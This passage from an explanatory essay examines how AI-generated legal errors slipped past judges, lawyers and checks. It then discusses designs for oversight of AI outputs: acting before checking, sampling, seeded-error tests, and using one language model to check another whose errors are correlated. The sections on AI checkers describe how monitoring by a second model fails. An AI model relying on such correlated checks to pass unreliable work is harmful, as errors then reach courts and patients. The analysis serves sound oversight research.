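ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes all three. Neals's opinion cited a 2007 decision, *In re Intelligroup Securities Litigation*, as holding executives responsible for certifications they had signed while knowing of serious failures in the company's controls. The court had actually dismissed that suit and declined to infer from the certifications that the executives knew anything. The opinion also attributed quotes to real decisions that don't contain them, and attributed statements to CorMedix and its chief executive that nobody had accused them of making.

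All three mistakes reported a company's win as a win for its shareholders, the side Neals ruled for. A colleague who checked only whether the opinion's argument held together would have found precedents that seemed to support it. Looking up the case names might not have helped much either, since Above the Law found no sign of invented cases, though the opinion apparently gave the wrong court and year for one of the three.

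The letter reached Neals after 22 days. He withdrew the opinion the next day and filed a corrected one on 19 August, according to Law360 (2025). Lawyers in a similar suit against another drug company had found some of the errors in July, before the letter reached him, after the shareholders in that suit cited his opinion. In both suits, the people who found the errors worked for the side that the opinion hurt, so they had a strong reason to open the cases it relied on.

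In October, after Senator Charles Grassley asked whether AI was involved, Neals (2025) wrote to the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against both his rules and the law school's. He said his staff normally put every draft through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but this early draft was put on the public record by mistake without that review.

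Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, sent a similar explanation. On 20 July 2025 he had issued a temporary restraining order, an urgent order that blocks an action until the court can hear both sides properly. According to MeriTalk, the order named people who weren't parties to the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Anyone with the court's file could have found most of these errors without legal research. The defendants asked for a correction, and a new order replaced it within three days.

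In August, Wingate refused to explain how the errors had got in (Mealey's, *Judge Won't Clarify How Opinion Came To Include Errors*, 2025). In October, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a drafting assistant, and that his office had posted an early draft before its normal review. He blamed the skipped review rather than a lack of time, though restraining orders are often urgent and he mentioned a busy docket.

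If both accounts are right, neither case shows whether the normal reviewers would have caught the errors, because they never saw the drafts. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed the rulings. Neither judge explains in his letter whether he read the draft before it went out, so each may have read it and missed the errors or approved it without checking. It is also unclear how many other people in either office saw the text.

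### An order written by the winning side

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a woman asked a trial court to reopen the judgment. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. Her former husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. In American courts, the winning side commonly writes a proposed order, which the judge edits or signs.

The woman pointed out the invented cases on appeal, and in June 2025 the appeal court set the order aside. A judge or an assistant could have looked up both cases in a couple of minutes. The judge presumably assumed the lawyer had read them, but the lawyer had the most to gain from a favourable citation.

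### Four briefs

More is known about the errors in lawyers' briefs, because judges often order a lawyer to explain what went wrong. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in California in September 2025, the lawyer said he had written drafts, used ChatGPT to improve them, and run the results through other AI tools to check for errors. He had not read the final text before filing it. In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon case, Lagesen (2026) describes a lawyer who used AI for research and drafting and didn't check the quotations and legal claims against the cases. The other two briefs were filed in federal appeals cases, the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) and *Dec v. Mullin*.

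| Case | What was wrong | What the lawyer did before filing | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Noland* | 21 of 23 quotations in the opening brief were invented | Ran the text through other AI tools | The judges |
| *Williams* | Six of nine cited cases had invented quotations or didn't support the point | Did not check against the cases | The opposing lawyer, then the judges |
| *Farris* | Three invented quotations, and two real cases misreported | Worked on the AI draft for six hours | The judges |
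| *Dec* | Two invented cases and one invented quotation | Says she copied the passage from another brief | The judges |

In *Farris*, Steven Howe, a lawyer for 40 years, was appealing against a longer sentence that his client had received for leading others in drug trafficking. He wrote in his brief that the Sixth Circuit had reversed such an increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. He also cited *United States v. Anthony*, where the court did cancel an increase, but he said there was no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, when the defendant had admitted being a supervisor.

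Howe's staff had produced the first draft with CoCounsel, the AI tool from Westlaw's publisher. He then spent six hours adding to it, but admitted that he hadn't adequately verified it. By the rough estimates for *Ortiz*, he could have found out who won in *Washington* in about five minutes.

The judges' first clue was the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They might have been less suspicious of a brief with an ordinary name, but they found the false quotations during their normal review of the case. They then removed Howe from the appeal, refused to pay him for it, and ordered new briefs, which delayed his client's case.

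In *Williams*, a lawyer asked to file a corrected brief after the opposing lawyer's reply pointed out several errors. Lagesen found problems in the correction too. A chart attached to the ruling lists seven citations from the original brief, and the opposing lawyer had objected to only three of them. The court found that at least two of the other four didn't support what the brief claimed. Even someone who knows that a brief is unreliable, and is paid to attack it, may not report all its errors.

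Opposing lawyers can also miss the errors. In *Noland*, they seem to have learnt of the invented citations only when the court ordered an explanation, according to ABA Journal. In *Dec*, the government's lawyers didn't notice that two cited cases didn't exist. In another case, a Minnesota court wrote that judges "should not be left as the last line of defense" against such citations. But opponents sometimes find subtle errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the man suing the department showed that a federal prosecutor's filing contained invented quotations and misstated what courts had held.

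### Why nobody caught them

The best-documented cause is that **no one checked**. The *Williams* lawyer admitted this, and both judges say their drafts did not go through review. The *Noland* lawyer did check, using other AI tools, but such tools are poor evidence about a case unless they retrieve the opinion and compare the draft with it. Failures like these show that people skip checks, but not whether the checks would have worked.

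**Checking only that the cited cases exist** would have passed every authority in Howe's briefs, though none of these lawyers claims to have done only this. It would also have passed a citation in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, an earlier Sixth Circuit case. According to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), one of the briefs in *Whiting* cited *United States v. Alvarez* as ruling that the First Amendment doesn't protect knowingly false statements. The main opinion in *Alvarez* rejected the idea that false speech is generally unprotected.

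EDRM's *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (2026) contrasts how courts have described the value of citation checks. Lagesen wrote that generating a brief with AI and then merely checking the citations "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law". If the same lawyer files the next brief in *Williams*, she must certify that she wrote it without generative AI and has read every case it cites. The judges in *Dec* were concerned that lawyers weren't checking citations, but didn't call such a check insufficient. They pointed out that a lawyer can now submit a whole brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis for checking.

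Both courts were probably right about the errors they considered, because the two suspect cases in *Dec* didn't exist, while the ones in *Williams* were real but misreported.

**Some trusted somebody else's draft.** The Georgia judge apparently trusted a lawyer, and Howe left staff to supervise the AI's work. The lawyer in *Dec* denied using AI and said she had presumably pasted the passage from another brief, which she couldn't find. The judges found this plausible, partly because the errors were few and mostly supported a point that nobody disputed. If she is right, somebody else's invented cases appeared in at least two briefs because each reader could assume that an earlier one had looked them up.

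Lawyers trusted other people's drafts long before AI. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) claims that many litigators copy citations from old filings or rely on a publisher's summary of a case, although a British lawyer with more than 30 years in practice replied that he had never seen this. The habit is safer if whoever first cited the case had read it, but when a language model wrote the first draft, perhaps nobody has read the case.

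Some lawyers didn't know enough about the software. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases often said they didn't know AI could invent things, or had treated a chatbot like a legal database. Howe was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, and its connection with Westlaw may have made it seem more reliable than a chatbot. Inexperience in law doesn't explain most of these cases. Howe had 40 years of legal experience, and the lawyer in *Dec* was a former chief immigration judge, according to Bott (2026), in *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief*.

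Only the explanations based on trust and lack of expertise involve someone looking at the text and missing the error. A few of these cases show misplaced trust, but none clearly shows a lawyer reading the right opinion and misunderstanding it. The experiment with planted errors in doctors' messages is better evidence of how often attentive professionals miss errors, although it did not involve legal work.

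Careful lawyers may miss more errors than anyone notices. A lawyer who looks up every case but misreads one leaves a single error, which is much harder to spot than 21 invented quotations.

### What the count of cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about content invented by AI. It listed about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software company. The total had roughly tripled in less than ten months.

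The threefold increase may reflect more lawyers using AI tools or judges looking harder for errors, so it doesn't show that the tools became three times as unreliable. The database also includes briefs filed by people without lawyers. It listed 239 American cases involving lawyers when the Fifth Circuit (2026) consulted it in February 2026. Nobody knows how many filings used AI and were accurate, so we can't calculate an error rate from the database.

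The database also under-represents subtle errors. It covers court decisions, not the larger number of fake citations that no court has written about, as Charlotin explains in a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. An error enters the database only if somebody notices it, a judge thinks it worth writing about, and there is some sign that AI was responsible.

Invented cases get through these steps more easily than misstated holdings. Searching for a case is quick, a search that finds nothing is hard to dispute, and lawyers rarely invent a case by accident. A lawyer can defend a misstated holding as a generous reading or an honest mistake, and lawyers overstated holdings long before they used AI.

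Suppose 1,000 briefs each cite an invented case and another 1,000 each misstate a real one. Readers notice 40% of the invented cases and 10% of the misstatements. Judges then mention AI when they write about half of the noticed inventions and a fifth of the noticed misstatements. The database would list 200 briefs with invented cases and 20 with misstatements, ten times as many, although the two errors were equally common. These percentages are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones.

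The database records misrepresented cases separately from fabricated ones. For example, Charlotin lists a British immigration matter from November 2025 with one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones. The fabricated case may prompt a judge to read the other citations closely. If so, a brief with only the four misrepresented cases would be less likely to appear in the database. As AI tools invent fewer cases, judges may lose a warning that the rest of a brief needs reading.

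### Does proper checking use up the time that AI saves?

Reading every case properly takes time, which may explain why lawyers skip it. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that it may take so much time that AI is often worth little to them. His measure is simple:

$$\text{net value} = \text{gain in efficiency} - \text{cost of verification}.$$

Yuvaraj argues that AI models can't tell whether a statement is true and don't show how they reached it, while lawyers must be able to stand by everything they submit. Lawyers therefore have to check everything by hand, and more thoroughly when the work is more important. In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls it a hypothesis that each gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater cost of checking. He doesn't conclude that lawyers should never use AI.

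The article in Slaw replies that lawyers already check the work of junior colleagues and experts, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page, even with checking. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long lawyers take. That is fair, but the article has no timings either. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Schwarcz and Choi in which AI helped law students draft documents faster. This is some evidence that AI speeds up the writing, but it doesn't settle the dispute, which is about the checking that follows.

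Whether AI saves a lawyer time if she checks its citations depends largely on whether she would have read the cases anyway. By the estimates for *Ortiz*, fully checking 20 cases takes almost 15 hours. Suppose a lawyer new to a subject would need 15 hours to find and read 20 cases and 10 hours to write the brief. With AI, she spends 3 hours editing and 15 checking, which saves 7 of those 25 hours. Now suppose an expert already knows the 20 cases she needs and would finish in 10 hours. If the AI gives her 20 unfamiliar cases, editing and checking take 18 hours, 8 more than she would need without AI.

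The British lawyer who replied to Slaw says that someone who finds a case by conventional research has usually seen the case itself, while someone checking an invented case may search for a long time before concluding that it doesn't exist. He adds that checking what the AI included won't reveal a relevant case it left out.

The same example shows why lawyers may be tempted to skip the reading. If the lawyer new to the subject made only the three quickest checks, which take 80 minutes for 20 cases, she would finish in under four and a half hours and appear to save more than 20 hours. Most of that saving would come from not reading the cases, and she could have skipped reading them without AI too.

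Yuvaraj is therefore probably right about some legal research but wrong as a general rule, since the work of checking does not always rise to match the work saved. The expert could give the AI her own 20 cases and ask it only to draft the argument, and she would quickly spot a false description of a case she knew. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists a similar option for lawyers who find that checking takes a lot of work: split up the task and use AI only for the parts where they know how reliable it is and can check the result. Its other options are to decline the work, do without the tool, verify everything even if that means redoing it, or check what they can and accept some risk on the rest, which may still leave them liable.

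A lawyer who compares only her own hours also leaves out the time and money her errors take from other people. In *Williams*, the opposing side billed about 23 hours, and the court ordered the first lawyer's side to pay the $8,044.25. The opposing side spent most of those hours writing a reply it would have needed anyway, but it spent some searching for quotations that didn't exist and rereading cases to see whether they could mean what the brief claimed.

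## What can be done where a human check cannot work?

Checking an AI output takes up hours of a lawyer's time, but in an emergency it delays a patient's care, and a hurried checker may also dismiss a true alert. Acting on an output before anyone has checked it can therefore be better, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When to act before checking

Suppose software raises an alert, and a service must choose between acting at once and checking first. Six numbers matter:

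- $p$, the chance that the alert is true
- $B$, the benefit of acting at once on a true alert
- $C$, the cost of acting on a false one
- $D$, the benefit lost when a check delays action on a true alert
- $s$, the share of false alerts that the check removes
- $m$, the share of true alerts that the check wrongly dismisses.

Acting at once gains $B$ on true alerts and loses $C$ on false ones, so the average alert is worth

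$$pB - (1-p)C.$$

If someone checks first, a share $m$ of the true alerts leads to no action, and the rest are worth only $B - D$ because help comes later. A share $1-s$ of the false alerts still gets through. The average alert is then worth

$$p(1-m)(B-D) - (1-p)(1-s)C.$$

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that checking is worthwhile only if

$$(1-p)sC > p\,[mB + (1-m)D].$$

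The left side is the cost of the false alarms avoided, and the right side is the cost of dismissing some true alerts and delaying the others.

In this example, $p = 0.18$, roughly the figure for the Copenhagen cardiac arrest alerts. The other numbers are invented. Acting at once on a true alert is worth 100 points, and the delay subtracts 5. The check dismisses 90% of false alerts and 10% of true ones. A needless trip loses 2 points for an ambulance and 10 for the area's only physician-staffed vehicle.

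| For every 100 alerts (18 true, 82 false) | Ambulance | Physician-staffed vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Points saved on the 73.8 false alerts removed | 148 | 738 |
| Points lost on the 1.8 true alerts dismissed | 180 | 180 |
| Points lost on the 16.2 true alerts delayed | 81 | 81 |
| Better choice | Act at once | Check first |

With these numbers, having a dispatcher check alerts before sending an ambulance would be a mistake even if the check were instant, because dismissing true alerts would lose more than the check saves. Greater accuracy might change that, since checking becomes worthwhile if she dismisses fewer than about 3.4% of true alerts. In Copenhagen, dispatchers failed to recognise about 7% of the arrests that had an alert on screen.

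The formula compares only two options. Ignoring every alert is a third, and it is better than acting on every alert once the penalty for a needless response exceeds about 22 points. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time and the cases that the software never flags.

A more serious problem is that the formula adds up harms to different people. A patient whose heart has stopped benefits from a quick ambulance, but the next caller may wait longer because the ambulance is out on a false alarm. Adding these together assumes that a large enough benefit to one person makes up for the harm to another. A false alarm also does more harm when fewer ambulances are free, so the same choice may be right at 3 a.m. but wrong on a busy Saturday night.

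The estimates are also uncertain, particularly $s$ and $m$, which few services measure. It is sensible to repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values. If the answer stays the same, the uncertainty doesn't matter much. In the ambulance example, the answer changes between $m$ = 3% and $m$ = 4%, and few services could estimate their own $m$ that precisely.

### Automatic action within fixed limits

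Where acting at once is better, software can act by itself, and a limit on what it does can keep $C$ small. Brokers already reject orders above a set size. A dispatch service could let software send an ambulance but leave the physician-staffed vehicle to a dispatcher. The service could also allow at most two ambulances out at once on unchecked alerts, because a needless trip does more harm when few ambulances remain.

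With 82 false alerts in every 100, those two ambulances would often be on needless trips when a third alert arrived. That alert would have to wait for a dispatcher even if it was real. As in trading, limits also do not stop mistakes of an ordinary size.

### A safe default, or a delay

Some outputs can wait to be checked. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that researchers treat an unchecked AI contribution as provisional until a "decision gate", the point at which the next stage of work would depend on it. Before the work passes the gate, someone accountable has to check the contribution or openly accept the risk of relying on it. Until then, an error does little harm as long as everyone can see that the contribution is unchecked.

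Mathematicians can leave an AI-written manuscript alone until they have time to check it, because nobody has to use a new theorem right away. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 such manuscripts at different stages of verification, and it later revised or withdrew some of them. The danger starts when someone bases another proof on an unchecked one.

The proposal is a commentary without data. One weakness is that a busy team can accept the risk at every gate with one click, much as the Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings.

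A reviewer may also miss the deadline, so someone has to decide in advance what happens in that case. The safe default for an AI-drafted refund is to hold the payment, but for a possible cardiac arrest it is to send the ambulance, because waiting is the main danger. Sometimes neither going ahead nor stopping is safe, as when a trading firm would have to stop its software halfway through a pair of trades.

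### Steps that can be undone

An ambulance can set off while the dispatcher is still asking questions, and turn back if it isn't needed. In the example, acting at once on 100 alerts scores 164 points below a perfect response because of needless trips. Checking first scores 277 points below, because the check dismisses some patients, delays others, and still lets some false alarms through.

The dispatcher could instead send the ambulance at once and recall it only on strong evidence, such as hearing the patient talk. Suppose she recalls it for 1% of the true alerts and half of the false ones, and each recalled false alert adds half a point to the total. The total then falls to about 120 points, lower than with either of the other choices.

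She has to be cautious about recalling the ambulance, though. If she recalled it whenever she would normally dismiss an alert, she would turn it away from 10% of the real patients. The total would be about 233 points, which is worse than never recalling it.

Some steps are harder to undo than they look. Hawaii's emergency agency could cancel its missile alert, but took 38 minutes to tell everyone. A trading firm can sell shares it bought by mistake, but only at whatever price it can get. Undoing an error also requires knowing what else depends on it, so Celik and Al-Hashimi want researchers to record which claims depend on which others. When a claim fails a test, researchers would then review every claim that depends on it.

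### Checking a sample afterwards

When outputs take effect too fast for people to check, or there are too many to check them all, a reviewer can examine a random sample later. The review comes too late to help the people those outputs affected, but it shows how often the software makes mistakes and whether they are becoming more common.

Suppose a clinic sends 10,000 automatic messages a month and a nurse checks 300 of them, chosen at random. If 1% of messages were wrong, there would be only about a 5% chance that her sample contained no errors:

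$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

A clean sample is therefore fairly good evidence that fewer than 1% of messages are wrong, but 1% of 10,000 is still 100 messages. If the nurse catches only half of the errors she reads, a clean sample shows only that the error rate is probably below about 2%.

Sampling detects common faults much sooner than rare ones, so it is a poor defence against rare disasters. If an update spoils one message in five, a nurse who checks ten a day, and recognises the fault when she sees it, has an 89% chance of finding it on the first day. If it spoils one in a hundred, her chance is under 10% a day. At 300 checks a month, a fault in one message out of 100,000 would take nearly 28 years to find, on average.

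The sample has to be random, because complaints and lawsuits reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. The reviewer also needs evidence that was not available at the time. For Seattle's nurse line, that would mean the hospital records of a random sample of transferred callers.

### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test measures what share of errors a reviewer catches by placing known errors among real outputs. Suppose a hospital plants 20 errors among 1,000 drafted messages, and its doctors catch 8, or 40%. They also find 12 real errors that month. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about $12 / 0.4 = 30$ real errors, and about 18 of them reached patients.

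With only twenty planted errors, the doctors' true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%, which would mean between about 20 and 55 real errors. Planting more errors would narrow the range, but each one takes up the doctors' time.

The estimate also depends on how realistic the planted errors are. A wrong date is easier to spot than a plausible drug that doesn't suit the patient, so a test that used only wrong dates would overstate how well doctors catch errors. Real mistakes from past months are probably the best errors to plant. The hospital needs a reliable way to stop any planted error that the doctor misses, or the test could hurt a patient.

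Reviewers who know about the test may pay more attention. This makes a one-off test misleading but could be an advantage of a permanent one, since people who rarely see an error tend to stop looking. The test should also count good outputs wrongly rejected, because a reviewer scored only on errors caught could get full marks by rejecting everything. For a system that raises alerts, planting both true and false ones would give the service its own estimates of $s$ and $m$.

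### A second reader who has not seen the answer

A second reader helps most when she forms her own view before seeing anyone else's. If two people each independently catch 60% of errors, together they catch 84%, because only 16% get past both.

Real readers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and two readers each catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each reader catches 60% of all errors, but together they catch only 75%, because the pair misses 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones.

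Hiding the AI's answer keeps both readers from starting with the same suggestion, which is one important cause of shared mistakes. Htin describes a version in which a judge enters reasons for a sentence before seeing the software's risk score. If the reasons and the score conflict, the system prompts the judge to reconcile them. Htin gives no data on how well this works. In the experiment with alien patients, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed fewer of its mistakes, but under time pressure they also took longer.

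A blind second reader has to do the whole job again, which takes perhaps a minute for a tumour estimate and several days for a legal memo. The method also works only when the answers are easy to compare, like percentages rather than essays. And a second reader can't correct bad evidence. If a caller wrongly says that the patient is breathing, two dispatchers who hear the call will probably both believe it.

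### Another AI as the checker

Software can read every output without getting tired, so many developers now use one language model to check another. The check adds little if both models make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies made them.

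Recent models also tend to make errors on the same questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

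A rough calculation shows what this does to a second check. If each model is wrong with probability $q$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong is

$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.08$ and $\rho = 0.56$, this is about 4.8%, compared with 0.64% if the errors were independent.

| In 10,000 decisions | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
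| First model is wrong | 800 | 800 |
| Second model disagrees and exposes the error | 736 | 324 |
| Second model makes the same error | 64 | 476 |

The second model exposes only 40% of the first one's errors, although it is 92% accurate.

Adding more models helps less than one would expect. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for how many independent judges $n$ correlated ones are worth:

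$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Two studies of forecasting found even stronger correlations. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested copies of the same model, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared older models from three developers. The second study also cites a typical range for human forecasters. The table applies the formula to all of them.

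| Judges or forecasters | Correlation of errors | Worth how many independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model, forecasting | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, comparing answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each, comparing answers | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three people, forecasting | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |

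The rows come from different tasks, so only large differences between them mean much. The small models are the most independent but were right only 63% of the time. Independence alone does not help. Hossain and colleagues found that a majority vote of the three strong models (93.3%) beat one that mixed strong and weak models (91.5%).

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture (2026)* raises a fair objection to all such figures. Even unrelated models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so how much of the correlation reflects a shared flaw depends on how one measures difficulty and which models one compares. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and found almost no change on these questions. But they measured difficulty by how often the small models failed, which may be a poor guide to what is hard for the strong ones. The cause makes little difference to someone who relies on the second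 check, since an error that both models make gets through either way.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of the shared errors came from flawed questions, since a few relied on a document that the models never saw and one contained a misprint.

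Someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained a lot from the vote, since the average model was right about 75% of the time. Manrique and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that voting doesn't help. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote can't show which one.

They also tested how well an AI checker spots faulty legal citations in longer answers. The checker classified 45.2% of the cited laws as real but not supporting the point, and 1.6% as nonexistent. If those figures are right, checking only whether each law exists would catch about one in thirty of the faulty citations. A legal team compared a sample of the checker's decisions with the laws themselves and agreed with it on 91% of the answers that cited a law. In that sample, the checker missed some bad citations but never flagged a sound one. This is encouraging, but the checker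 worked from answers that experts had written in advance, which a lawyer with a new question doesn't have.

Choosing a different model for the second check may still help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, with five planted errors in each. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the pieces, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%.

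The gain may come from the other model's skill rather than from its being a different model, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work in a fresh session. Song works alone, the paper has not been peer reviewed, and the mixed pair still missed over 40% of the errors.

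Disagreement between models is therefore more useful than agreement. In the example of 10,000 decisions, the two models would disagree on about 650. A person who examined only those cases, and judged them all correctly, would find 324 of the first model's 800 errors by reading 6.5% of the outputs. The other 476 would remain because the models agree on them. Finding those errors requires other evidence, such as the text of the court's opinion or a random sample that includes cases where the models agree.

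### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act* quotes point 5(d) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. That point covers AI meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency services or set their priority, and to triage emergency patients. Software like Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts seems to qualify, as would prompts like Seattle's if a European city used them. An agent that answers only non-emergency calls is a less clear case, because it still has to recognise any emergencies among them.

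Annex III does not list algorithmic trading. Its financial entries, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, cover credit scores and the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals. The separate rules on testing, limits and kill switches still apply to trading software in Europe.

The oversight rules themselves are in the European Commission's *Article 14*. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable the people assigned to it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

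- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The article doesn't generally require prior approval, so live supervision can satisfy it. It also sets no minimum time for a check or minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though both may have seen the system's answer. National or EU law can also waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum.

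Knowing about automation bias may do little to reduce it. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of a clearly marked safe one, even though it had malfunctioned earlier. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on providers and does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a company that sells dispatch software can warn dispatchers not to trust it too much, but the emergency service decides how many calls each dispatcher handles.

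These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The oversight rules for systems listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027. They will cover a system already in use before then only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public emergency service that buys its software in 2027 and doesn't change the design may therefore have until August 2030. The amendment also weakened a duty on companies, which must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

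### Who takes the blame

Naming a human reviewer may do more to settle who gets blamed than to prevent harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can likewise absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the company that built or bought the system.

Htin's main example is a self-driving Uber car that hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with her family. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin sees the driver's distraction as what happens to anyone who has to watch a machine that rarely fails.

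That explanation is only partly convincing. People do lose concentration when they monitor a reliable system, and Uber could have planned for that, but the driver could also have watched the road. It is more convincing where even an attentive person could not have helped, as when a clinician has to confirm a pattern that only the software can detect. Social workers who use risk scores can be in a similar position. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override a score and a child is hurt, and for enforcing a biased score if they follow one.

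This doesn't mean organisations should remove the reviewer. The doctors who missed two-thirds of the planted errors in drafted messages still caught the other third, which would otherwise have reached patients. The Citigroup trader made an expensive mistake but stopped the sale before it cost far more. A person can also notice a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for, and hear an appeal from somebody the system has treated badly.

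Htin would keep the reviewer but make the organisation responsible for giving them a realistic chance of catching errors. This includes showing reviewers when the system is unsure and training them on its failures as well as its normal operation. Htin illustrates the need for training with the 2021 crash of a Sriwijaya Air flight, which involved ordinary automation. The pilots did not notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned, and by the time the autopilot disengaged they could not recover.

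Htin uses the Learned Hand formula, a test from American law, to decide who was negligent. Under this test, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a clearer warning screen would cost a hospital $50,000 and would remove a 1% chance of a $10 million injury. The expected loss is $100,000, so the hospital is negligent if it doesn't install the screen, regardless of what the doctor using the old one did.

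The test requires a probability, which organisations often don't have. Htin therefore proposes that organisations report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Seeded-error tests would provide more evidence. If a hospital's own tests showed that its doctors miss most errors, the hospital would find it hard to argue that the doctor who missed the next one was solely to blame.
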